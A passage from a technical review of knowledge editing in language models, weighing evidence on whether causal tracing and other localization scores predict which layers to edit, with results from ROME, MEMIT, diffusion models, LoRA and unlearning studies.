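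Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked at direction as well as size. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B. Editing success and general language ability held for about 1,000 edits but had almost vanished by the end. By then, the directions that the original matrix amplifies most had rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to where they started. One of the two measures of this damage fell sharply only after about 1,500 edits, later than performance did, so the timing is weak evidence that the damage caused the decline. The remedy is stronger evidence, because when they removed the part of each update that touches those directions, MEMIT kept 83.5% efficacy on ZsRE after 10,000 edits.

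These remedies change what the editor writes, not which layers it writes to. Results also depend heavily on the model. After long series of single edits, AlphaEdit's efficacy on ZsRE was 97% in Qwen2.5-7B, 86% in GPT-J and 22% in Llama-3-8B. A study that makes each edit in a fresh copy of the model can't show which layers would hold up under many successive edits.

### From test prompts to free use

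All of this assumes that test scores reflect what people see when they use the edited model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined that assumption in *The Mirage of Model Editing* using QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They edited only answers that a model had got wrong, made each edit in a fresh copy, and scored the results as they would for any question-answering system. In Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods corrected 38.5% of the answers on average, compared with about 96% under the standard scoring for model edits.

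Harder questions explain little of this drop. The same change in scoring lowered average success from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

One cause is teacher forcing, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) defines as feeding the model the question and the right answer together and reading its predictions for all the answer tokens at once. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model would have started with "Marie", the test still supplies "Wilhelm" and gives credit for the tokens that follow. Standard tests also cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides what the model would have written next.

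Yang and colleagues changed these conditions step by step on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. In this table each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
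| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

For fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT, success drops most when the model is allowed to finish its answer. Edited models repeated themselves, drifted off topic or contradicted what they had just written, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". This is not very surprising, because ROME and MEMIT optimize only the probability of the answer, not of the text after it. Some of these may be failures to stop generating rather than failures to edit the fact, but the user gets a bad answer either way.

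Teacher forcing matters only when the answer has more than one token. Park and Jo counted 20,534 single-token answers among CounterFact's 20,877 for Llama-3, so teacher forcing can hardly inflate scores on that dataset. They also found that longer answers cause additional problems in diffusion models. Extra text that a model generates after the answer affects CounterFact as it does any other dataset.

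The standard test doesn't seem to rank the options correctly. If it did, it could be useful even though it exaggerates success. Across the 17 combinations of method and model that Yang and colleagues tried on QAEdit, the standard and realistic success rates correlate at about −0.25. Without GRACE and WISE, which add parameters instead of changing existing ones, the correlation is about 0.24. With so few points, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. By the trial-level criterion from medicine, the standard score is a poor surrogate for choosing between editing methods. It might still be a good one for choosing between layers with a single method, but that would need its own test because Yang and colleagues compared only methods.

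Human readers notice differences that automatic scores miss. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts that GPT-2 XL wrote after being edited with ROME and after constrained fine-tuning. The automatic fluency scores were almost identical, at 621.9 and 621.4, but the volunteers found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

Repeated editing lowers success much further. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, success under realistic scoring averaged 40.5% for fine-tuning and about 3% for the other methods. More recent editors have not closed the gap, even for single edits. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues reported that their editor made 32.5% of previously wrong QAEdit answers at least partly correct in one diffusion model and 44.6% in another.

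### One site, several outcomes

The choice of layer affects some of these outcomes far more than others. For ROME in GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found that the edit layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, 27.9% in the paraphrase score and 1.1% in the neighbourhood score. The rewrite figure is probably so high largely because edits fail at the last layer. Even so, a score that ranks layers has some chance of predicting whether an edit changes the target fact, but almost no chance of predicting whether it leaves neighbouring facts unchanged.

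The best layer to edit can also depend on which outcome is measured. Hase and colleagues tested whether an edited model still assigned high probability to its own earlier descriptions of the subject, for example that Paris is a city. Edits to later layers generally did better on this test, while edits to earlier layers mostly did better on the other scores. A localization score that points to early layers could therefore predict some outcomes well and others badly.

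The claim that a localization score predicts edit success is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure of success, the kind of prompt, the number of earlier edits, and whether the model wrote its answer freely or only had to rank one given answer above another.

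## Do localization scores predict which edits succeed?

People who choose edit sites by a localization score rely on an argument with two premises:

1. The score shows where the model stores the fact.
2. The best place to change a fact is where the model stores it.

If both are true, the best place to edit is the site with the highest score. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to choose ROME's edit layer from causal traces averaged over many facts.

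Traces of individual facts fit the argument less well. When Hase and colleagues traced facts in GPT-J one at a time, many traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well away from the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Both methods still work on most facts. Either the location of the peak doesn't matter much, or edits to these facts are worse in some way that average success rates don't show.

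### The first direct test

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, since a fact must be in the model before it can be located. For each fact, they computed the tracing effect at each layer. They then edited the fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time, and recorded the rewrite score, which is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain.

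At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer were slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

They also pooled all the layers and fitted three regressions to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each predictor explains:

| Predictors of the rewrite score | $R^2$ |
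|---|---|
| Edit layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The layer that ROME edits predicts the rewrite score very well, and adding the tracing effect improves the prediction by 0.1 percentage points.

The $R^2$ of 0.947 for choice of layer may reflect little more than the difference between the last layer and the others. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little for any predictor to explain among the other eight. In the regressions that Hase and colleagues report, predictions from the layer were typically off by 0.073. As a rough check, suppose that the average score was 0.98 at eight layers and zero at layer 28, with this much scatter around the averages. The contrast between layer 28 and the rest would then produce an $R^2$ of 0.947 by itself.

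The ceiling was partly deliberate. ROME can easily score above 99%, but the researchers tuned it to score at most 99% at layer 6 to avoid doing worse on paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

### Five kinds of edit

The same study contains a good reply to the objection that ROME's scores hardly vary, because it also covers edits with much more varied results. Hase and colleagues added three editing methods: MEMIT spread over five layers, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or of five. They also added four editing problems, partly in the hope of finding one where localization would help. With the Paris example, the five problems are:

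| Problem | What the edit should do | $R^2$ from layer alone, across four methods | Added by tracing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Italy" | 0.677 to 0.947 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides "Paris" | 0.067 to 0.751 | 0 to 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "France" less likely | 0.643 to 0.925 | 0 to 0.003 |
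| Fact amplification | Make "France" more likely | 0.383 to 0.905 | 0 to 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make it answer "France" even when noise hides "Paris" | 0.345 to 0.697 | 0.003 to 0.032 |

Hase and colleagues report an average $R^2$ of 58.5% from the layer alone, although the twenty values they list average 61%. Either way, about two fifths of the variation is between facts edited at the same layer. Adding tracing effects could have accounted for much of that variation, but it raised $R^2$ by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

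Fact forcing is the best case, as the researchers intended. It uses the same noisy input as causal tracing, but a weight change, rather than a restored state, has to bring back "France". With fine-tuning, the tracing effect added 2.7 points for one layer and 3.2 points for five.

The 3% figure slightly understates this link. With five-layer fine-tuning, the tracing effect accounted for about 9% of the 36.6% of variation that the layer left unexplained. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 among facts edited at the same layer, which is weak but real. Hase and colleagues attribute it to the noisy input, because changing the target answer or switching from raising to lowering a probability made little difference in the other problems. But ROME and MEMIT had the same input, and the tracing effect added only 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points for them, so the noisy input can't be the whole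 explanation. Editing a model to recall facts from noisy input also has little practical use.

The main result also survived a series of checks:

- On ZsRE, where ROME's results varied more, the layer explained 79.5% of the variation and the tracing effect 4.2%.
- In GPT-2 XL, tracing effects added at most about 2 points.
- Knockout scores predicted edits no better than tracing effects did.
- Restoring ten layers instead of five, or using only the effect at the subject's last token, changed nothing important.
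- For paraphrases, tracing effects added at most about 3 points, and for neighbouring facts at most 2.

Even for 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, adding the tracing effect raised the $R^2$ only from 0.927 to 0.929. Location should matter for these facts because they seem to sit in one place. If most other facts are spread thinly over the whole network, location can't matter much for them, because every edit hits part of the fact.

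The negative sign of the correlation at layer 6 is less robust. With the ROME paper's original measures, which are not rescaled for each fact, the correlation was −0.006. The negative result therefore does not show that high-scoring layers are bad places to edit.

### How weak a link could the test have missed?

A study of 652 facts has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11 at the usual significance level. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation at layer 6 runs from about −0.20 to −0.05, so the lack of a positive correlation there is not due to a small sample.

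A ceiling on measured edit success could hide a link to localization scores. If 99% of edits pass a test, an underlying correlation of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.11. This is only a rough guide because the rewrite score is graded rather than pass or fail, but it suggests that the ROME result alone may not rule out a moderate link. The fine-tuning results make a hidden link less likely. In error injection with one-layer fine-tuning, the choice of layer left 24% of the variation in edit success unexplained, and adding the tracing effect explained only 0.2 percentage points more.

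Noise in the score is harder to rule out, since a fact's trace depends on the sentence that states it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced several wordings of the same facts in GPT-2 XL. The traces peaked at layers 16, 12 and 20 for three sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and at layers 18 and 14 for two sentences about the Space Needle. These are a few examples from a demonstration of a software tool, and the peaks stayed in the same broad region. Still, if rephrasing the sentence can move a fact's highest-scoring layer by eight, a score from one prompt is a poor way to identify a single layer.

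### Which premise fails?

Hase and colleagues largely accept that causal tracing reveals where a model's activations carry factual information, but they reject the premise that this shows where to intervene. Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. An edit to one layer can then override the contributions of five or ten other layers, whether earlier or later. The ROME formula is consistent with this, since it writes the new value whether or not the edited layer contributed to the old one.

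An example from Benz and colleagues looks like an override of this kind. They applied GPT-2 XL's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to get the model's provisional answer at that depth. For "Elon Musk was born in", no token related to South Africa entered the top ten until "Cape" appeared at layer 39 of 48. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace and left the rest of the process unchanged, "Germany" should have emerged at about the same depth as "South" did before the edit. The trace for this prompt had pointed to layer 7, and an edit there gave similar results.

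Meng and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2022, when they conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. They cited evidence that reordering transformer layers can have little effect on behaviour. Hase and colleagues are more puzzled by their own hypothesis, because they think swapping layers badly damages a model, and later layers should depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. Both groups cite a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues for these opposite claims about layer order. If the conjecture is right, the locate-then-edit argument can at most justify editing somewhere in the middle of the network, and tracing an individual fact would not help narrow the choice further.

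The first premise may also be wrong, since causal tracing restores activations and could easily point to the wrong weights. The GPT-J results can't separate the two explanations because nobody knows which weights in GPT-J hold a fact. Planting facts in known weights could separate them. Chang and colleagues trained new sentences into neurons they had chosen, and someone could similarly plant facts in a single layer, then try to overwrite them there and at other layers. If the edits worked equally well at every layer, the second premise would be false however good the localization method was.

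In the fact erasure experiments, ROME and MEMIT write a vector that makes "France" less likely, and they can do that from many layers. They don't remove the fact, which should require knowing where it is, so these experiments don't test the second premise.

### Averages and individual facts

A score can be useless for individual facts and still identify the best layer for all of them. Here is an invented example with four facts and three layers. Each cell gives a fact's localization score at a layer and then the success of an edit there:

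| | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.5, 75% | 0.3, 95% | 0.2, 85% |
| Fact B | 0.5, 65% | 0.7, 95% | 0.6, 85% |
| Fact C | 0.1, 75% | 0.3, 85% | 0.6, 75% |
| Fact D | 0.1, 65% | 0.7, 85% | 0.2, 75% |
| Average | 0.3, 70% | 0.5, 90% | 0.4, 80% |

Across layers, average success rises by exactly 10 points for each extra 0.1 in average score. Within any one layer, however, the correlation between score and success is zero. Editing each fact at its own highest-scoring layer gives an average success of 82.5%, barely better than the 80% from a random layer. Editing all four facts at layer 10, which has the highest average score, gives 90%.

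In these invented data, the layer alone has an $R^2$ of 0.73, the score alone 0.10, and both together 0.73, the same pattern as in GPT-J. A regression that treats each layer as its own category attributes to the layer everything that each layer's average score could have predicted. The GPT-J result is therefore strong evidence against fact-level prediction but much weaker evidence about layer-level prediction, which ROME's developers used to choose their layer.

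The regression also has a gap on the fact level. In the notation used earlier for edit success, Hase and colleagues fitted

$$Y_{i\ell} = b_\ell + c_\ell L_{i\ell} + \varepsilon_{i\ell}$$

with no term $a_i$ for how easy fact $i$ is to edit in general. Suppose that a famous fact scores 0.6 at layer 5 and 0.8 at layer 9, where edits reach 80% and 85%. An obscure fact scores 0.4 and 0.2, and edits to it reach 95% and 90%. Each fact does best at its own highest-scoring layer. But at both layers the fact with the higher score is the harder one to edit, so the regression would find a negative relation. Adding a term for each fact would solve this, and it would need no new edits.

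Results from Datta and colleagues put an upper limit on how much a fact-level localization score could improve edits. Using R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, they edited every fact at every layer. They then compared editing each fact at its own best layer, chosen with hindsight, with editing all facts at the single layer that was best on average. They measured rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly. On ZsRE, CounterFact and a set of recent facts from Wikidata, the gap was below 2.5 percentage points in all three of their models. On WikiBio, which has long biographical sentences, it was 0.9 points in LLaMA2-7B, 6.4 in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 in Gemma3-12B. No localization score can choose better layers than hindsight does, so for short facts there is almost nothing to gain from choosing a separate layer for each one, at least by this measure.

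The more useful question is whether average scores identify a good layer for a whole model.

### Two diffusion models with different answers

Park and Jo made the most detailed layer-level comparison, using masked diffusion language models. Such a model starts with an answer made up entirely of masks, predicts a token for every masked position at once, keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, and repeats until no masks are left. It can use words on both sides of a gap, so it might retrieve facts in a different place than an ordinary model, which writes from left to right.

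The researchers paired LLaDA-8B with Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size and depth, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights Dream's developers had started from. In all four models, causal tracing showed the usual peak at early-to-middle MLP blocks at the subject's last token, but the peaks were lower in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. On facts that LLaDA and Llama both predicted correctly with about equal confidence, LLaDA's peak was between 18% and 57% as high as Llama's.

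They then scored the layers of LLaDA and Dream with two other methods, activation times gradient and MLP knockout. Finally, they edited 500 CounterFact facts with an adapted MEMIT, moving a window of four layers through the network one step at a time. Rank correlations across windows show how far the results agree:

| Comparison | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and gradient attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
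| Tracing and knockout | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The localization methods agree with each other slightly more in Dream than in LLaDA, yet tracing is far worse at predicting which edits succeed in Dream. Agreement among the methods suggests that they measure the same thing, but it is no evidence that what they measure predicts edit success.

In Dream, tracing effects fall after the early-to-middle layers, while editing success stays high over a much broader range. A rank correlation uses only the order of the windows, and where nearly all edits work, that order can be due to chance. At Dream's best window, 97% of edits succeeded, and with 500 facts that rate has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. The correlation of 0.33 may therefore be another ceiling effect. Even so, someone editing Dream wouldn't need the trace to choose among those layers.

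The 0.98 in LLaDA is the best evidence for layer-level prediction so far, but it is easy to overrate. Neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, so there are far fewer independent comparisons than windows. Both curves are also smooth, high in the early-to-middle layers and low near the end, so always editing somewhat before the middle, without tracing, might work nearly as well.

For their own edits, Park and Jo used the sweep rather than tracing to choose the window that worked best: layers 1 to 4 in Llama-3, 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, and 4 to 7 in both diffusion models. They also tested three more diffusion models. In the smallest, DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect peaked at the subject's first token, but 62% of edits succeeded there, compared with 91% at the last token.

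### The right site and a failed edit

CounterFact answers are nearly all one token long. When Park and Jo switched to longer answers, edits at the same layers of the diffusion models mostly failed:

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% |

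The cause is how MEMIT finds the vector it writes. The adapted version searches for a vector that makes the model predict the whole answer while every answer position is still masked. The model always predicts a one-token answer under this condition. With a longer answer, it fills in one token and then has to predict the rest from a partly completed answer, which the search never covered.

To test this explanation, the researchers took LLaDA edits that got every token right in the fully masked state, then revealed one correct token. In 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the length of the answer, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. Failed answers often contained part of the target. For example, one edit was supposed to produce "trance", which the model splits into "tr" and "ance", but the model wrote "dance".

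The remedy was to include partly revealed answers in the search, with a random selection of tokens filled in at each step. This raised success on four-token answers from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. The new search also ran for longer, but that explains only part of the gain. In LLaDA, a search of the same length without revealed tokens reached 39%.

Edit success can vary widely even when the edited site stays the same. In LLaDA, where tracing ranked the layers almost perfectly, editing the same four layers succeeded 92% or 27% of the time depending on the length of the answer, and the localization score could not have predicted this difference. At best, a good score can predict which sites are better to edit than others, given an editing method that works.

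### Tests on newer models

GPT-J dates from 2021, so it matters whether the result holds for later models. Datta and colleagues report that Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis confirmed it in additional models. Their own experiments extend to Gemma3-12B, released in 2025, and compare ways of choosing one layer for a whole dataset. On ZsRE, the chosen layers gave the following rewrite accuracy:

| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Gradient score | Search on about 100 facts |
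|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 85.4% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 95.8% | 95.9% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 82.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% | 93.3% |

Tracing beat the average of three random layers in every model, though by almost nothing in LLaMA2. It also scored 2 to 6 points higher on an overall measure that includes paraphrases, unrelated facts and simple inferences. Average tracing scores therefore contain some information about where to edit. However, three random layers are a small sample, and drawing one from the end of the network would lower the baseline considerably.

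A small search chose better layers than tracing in every comparison. The difference was large on WikiBio, where trying every layer on about 30 examples found layers with rewrite accuracy 10 to 17 points higher than that of the layers tracing chose. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because it selected layers by the same measure that the table reports. But this is also the practical advantage of searching, since people can select layers by whatever measure they care about.

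Their gradient score did better than tracing in most comparisons. For each layer, it multiplies the gradient of the model's error on the old answer by the gradient of its error on the new one:

$$\phi_\ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}(\text{old answer}_i)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}(\text{new answer}_i)$$

where $\theta_\ell$ are the weights of layer $\ell$. The score is high if both errors are sensitive to the same weights in the same direction. Datta and colleagues show that a high score guarantees, to a first approximation, that a small weight change is enough to write the new answer. Part of the score thus concerns the planned edit, whereas causal tracing looks only at the old fact.

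On WikiBio, ignoring the old answer and ranking layers by the gradient for the new answer alone lowered GPT-2 XL's overall score from 0.733 to 0.494. In LLaMA2 and Gemma3 the results were identical to the last digit, presumably because both versions selected the same layer. So only one of the three models provides evidence that locating the old fact helps.

The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit, so no single ranking of layers can match every goal. In GPT-2 XL on ZsRE, counting layers from 0 to 47, layer 19 was best for rewriting the fact, 17 for paraphrases, 29 for inferences and 47 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. Layer 47 is the last layer, and an edit there leaves unrelated answers unchanged because it has almost no effect.

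Two other studies from 2026 suggest that choosing layers separately for each fact may help in harder settings. *HiEdit* (2026) trains a selector to choose layers for each fact in a long series of edits to Llama-3-8B. The selector did better than random layer choices, especially at preserving unrelated answers and earlier edits. It tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and 14 and 15 for facts about diseases, though this pattern comes from only 32 examples. Because the selector learns from the results of edits, its success isn't evidence that localization scores predict which edits succeed. Random choice is also a weaker baseline than the best fixed layer.

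The other study, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits Gemma3 as a multimodal model, one that handles images as well as text. Editing the layers chosen by causal tracing scored 75.0% on a fine-grained test of generalization, compared with 70.9% for editing the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input raised the fine-grained score to 76.3% but lowered the ordinary generalization score from 93.3% to 91.1%. The last three layers are a weak baseline if late layers are generally poor places to edit.

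*Specialist Mediators* (November 2026) cites the well-known negative result from GPT-J as a reason not to assume that causal tracing finds the best layer. Researchers still choose layers by tracing, as in the *Moir* experiments on three current models. *Moir* traced each model before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, and found that Qwen3's peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14. If the locate-then-edit argument is right, the best layer to edit in Qwen3 should also have moved by about six layers. Editing a hundred facts at both layers in both versions would be enough to test this.

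## Does confining updates to localized components help?

ROME and MEMIT calculate a weight change with a formula. Another way to edit a model is to use localization to select weights, then train only those weights further on examples of the desired behaviour. This suits behaviours that can't be written as a single key and value, such as a habit of asking needless questions. Researchers also use it for unlearning, the removal of knowledge or an ability from a model.

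### Why the comparison needs three arms

Suppose that training 800 of a model's 4,000 components works better than training all of them. The localization method may have chosen well. But training fewer components also limits how much of the model can change, and that could help whichever components they are. A fair comparison therefore has a third arm, the random-site control, which trains 800 components picked at random. If $Y$ is the outcome in each arm, then

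$$Y_{\text{localized}} - Y_{\text{all}} = (Y_{\text{random}} - Y_{\text{all}}) + (Y_{\text{localized}} - Y_{\text{random}})$$

Here $Y_{\text{random}} - Y_{\text{all}}$ is the gain from training fewer components, and $Y_{\text{localized}} - Y_{\text{random}}$ is the gain from choosing them by localization.

The random set should have as many parameters as the localized one and the same mix of attention and MLP weights. Researchers should draw several random sets, since a single one may be unusually good or bad, and should tune the learning rate separately for each arm.

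In experiments with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to chosen layers and leaves the original weights unchanged, choosing layers by a score has not always beaten choosing them at random. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on a scheduling task with LoRA in 8 of its 36 layers. Accuracy was 39.8% with layers chosen by probing activations and 40.7% with random layers, a difference well within the noise. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) reports that training random layers of Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics preserved other abilities better than training every layer, and that layers chosen by a similarity score did better still.

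The comparison with training all layers also matters. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. With 12 of 36 layers trained, choosing them by a short calibration run gave a perplexity 25% lower than choosing them at random, the largest relative gain at any number of layers. The reported gap of 4.10 implies a perplexity of about 12.3 for the calibrated choice and 16.4 for the random one. Training all 36 layers gave 5.75, so choosing layers would have helped only someone who couldn't train them all. Training the first 12 layers would have captured about half of the gain over random choice.

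### Training the layers that look a fact up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest success for restricted training. It starts from the idea that a model recalls a fact in two stages. For the prompt "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", early MLP blocks look up the sport and add it to the vectors at the athlete's name. Later components extract it and use it to predict the next word.

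Causal tracing and similar methods measure effects on the output, so they may be biased towards extraction components, which act on the output directly. Training those components could stop the model from giving a fact in one question format but leave it able to give the same fact in another.

To find the lookup stage, the researchers trained probes at every layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These were in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact has too many different answers for such probes, so the researchers first identified the components that act directly on the output, and then the MLP blocks that affect the answer through those components.

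They trained equally many parameters in the lookup, output-based and random arms. One experiment tried to remove the models' knowledge of who plays basketball. The table gives the share of correct answers after training, where a low share is the goal in the first two columns of results:

| Trained components | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU, a broad knowledge exam |
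|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching (a gradient score) | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Everything | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The multiple-choice questions offered four sports, so a model that guessed would pick basketball a quarter of the time. By that standard, training all components removed the knowledge about as well as one could hope. Training only the lookup layers worked slightly better and lowered MMLU scores less. Both did far better than the output-based methods, which left most of the knowledge accessible in the multiple-choice format. Training only the components chosen by causal tracing worked much worse than training all of them.

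Training the randomly chosen components failed to remove the facts even with the original prompt, so the comparison with them is less informative than it looks. In their editing experiments, Guo and colleagues trained the random components with a learning rate they had tuned for causal tracing. If they did the same here, that may explain some of the failure.

Editing gave a stronger result for the lookup layers. When the researchers assigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport, training the lookup layers carried the new answers over to multiple-choice questions, with accuracy more than 40 percentage points higher than training other components. When they replaced a whole sport with golf, most choices of components did about equally well. On CounterFact, the lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice questions, but random components did better in one comparison on paraphrases, where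 the researchers edited 64 facts in four batches.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts would come back. They retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes, then asked about the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the lost answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. They describe both the random and the unrestricted baselines as "competitive" on this test, so this contrast is mostly evidence against causal tracing. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7%, so the test could not distinguish between the versions.

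Probing gave similar results. After output-based edits, probes could still recover the old sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy, and they recovered it least often after lookup edits. Part of this follows from the experimental design, since training a late layer can't change the activations of earlier ones.

These experiments are good evidence that the kind of localization matters, but weaker evidence that each fact or model needs to be localized separately. The lookup layers for sports were nearly the same in all three models, so a fixed rule to train MLP blocks 2 to 8 would have chosen almost the same weights. Guo and colleagues also tried scattered random MLP blocks, but that does not test the fixed rule.

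### Unlearning with and without the right weights

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to test whether unlearning works because updates are local. They concluded that unlearning does not require changing a strictly determined set of parameters. If so, updating a localized set can work even when updating other sets would too, so its success is weak evidence of where the model had stored the knowledge.

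Planting knowledge in known weights allows a more direct test. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal data about 1,200 people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. While a model learned about one group, only that group's weights could change. They then tested unlearning methods on removing the data of some groups while keeping the rest.

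Their measure of precision is the chance that a weight holding the unwanted data gets a higher change score than a weight elsewhere. A method that changes weights regardless of location scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method that was given the right weights and changed only those scored 0.915. SimNPO trains the whole model to avoid the unwanted answers, yet it removed the addresses nearly as well as the oracle, so targeting the right weights made little difference as judged by the model's answers.

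Confining the updates made more difference when the researchers tried to recover the removed data. They retrained the models on other people's data, then asked 200 times about each person whose data had been removed. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted recovery of numerical data, such as phone numbers, as well as the oracle did.

This is the best evidence so far that changing the weights where knowledge is stored makes its removal more durable, but the comparison has weaknesses. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, and Boglioni and colleagues did not test that objective on an equal number of random weights. The design favoured the oracle too, because the data to be kept was stored in other weights. In ordinary models, the same weights probably serve many facts, and Boglioni and colleagues caution that knowledge may not be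 very localized there.

The low precision of the methods that localize first is also weaker evidence against them than it seems, because they choose whole weight matrices or larger modules, whereas the planted weights were scattered at random through almost every layer. Even a perfect choice of layers would have had a precision of about 0.5. However, Boglioni and colleagues measured precision within the chosen modules and found it was no better.

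### Circuits that move during training

If training changes which components do the work, a localization score may be out of date before the edit is finished. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested this idea in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They traced circuits at many points during training and defined the distance between an earlier model $\theta$ and a later one $\theta'$ as

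$$CD = \sum_{i,j} \left| I(i \to j)^{\theta} - I(i \to j)^{\theta'} \right|$$

where $I(i \to j)$ is the effect on the output of disrupting the connection from component $i$ to component $j$. They also measured stability, the rank correlation between circuits found from two random samples of the same data.

The table shows four tasks in Mistral-7B. Induction means continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Distances are in units of $10^{-5}$:

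| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| ZsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The attention parts of circuits moved more than the MLP parts, though for a task about choosing "he" or "she", the MLP parts moved slightly more. Circuits for skills moved more than circuits for facts. Circuits moved even when the researchers trained only on examples the model already got right.

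Some of the measured movement may be noise. The two largest distances in the table occur where the circuits were least stable, and two different samples would differ somewhat even without any training. A sum over connections also tends to grow with the number of connections, and a model has many more attention heads than MLP blocks. Comparing two samples from the same untrained model would show how much of the distance to subtract.

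Chen and colleagues then compared training localized components, random components, and the full model. They trained the models on a target task while trying to preserve their performance on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Each component was a single weight matrix, and the random set had the same proportion of attention and MLP components as the localized set. On arithmetic, training 800 localized components, about a fifth of the total, gave better accuracy than training the full model, but no better than training 800 random components.

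Results were similar when the set held more or fewer than 800 components. Over nine set sizes from 500 to 4,000 components, accuracy on arithmetic averaged 73.7% with localized components and 73.4% with random ones. Chen and colleagues see an advantage for localization at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but at that size the set includes nearly 80% of the model's components, so the updates are barely localized.

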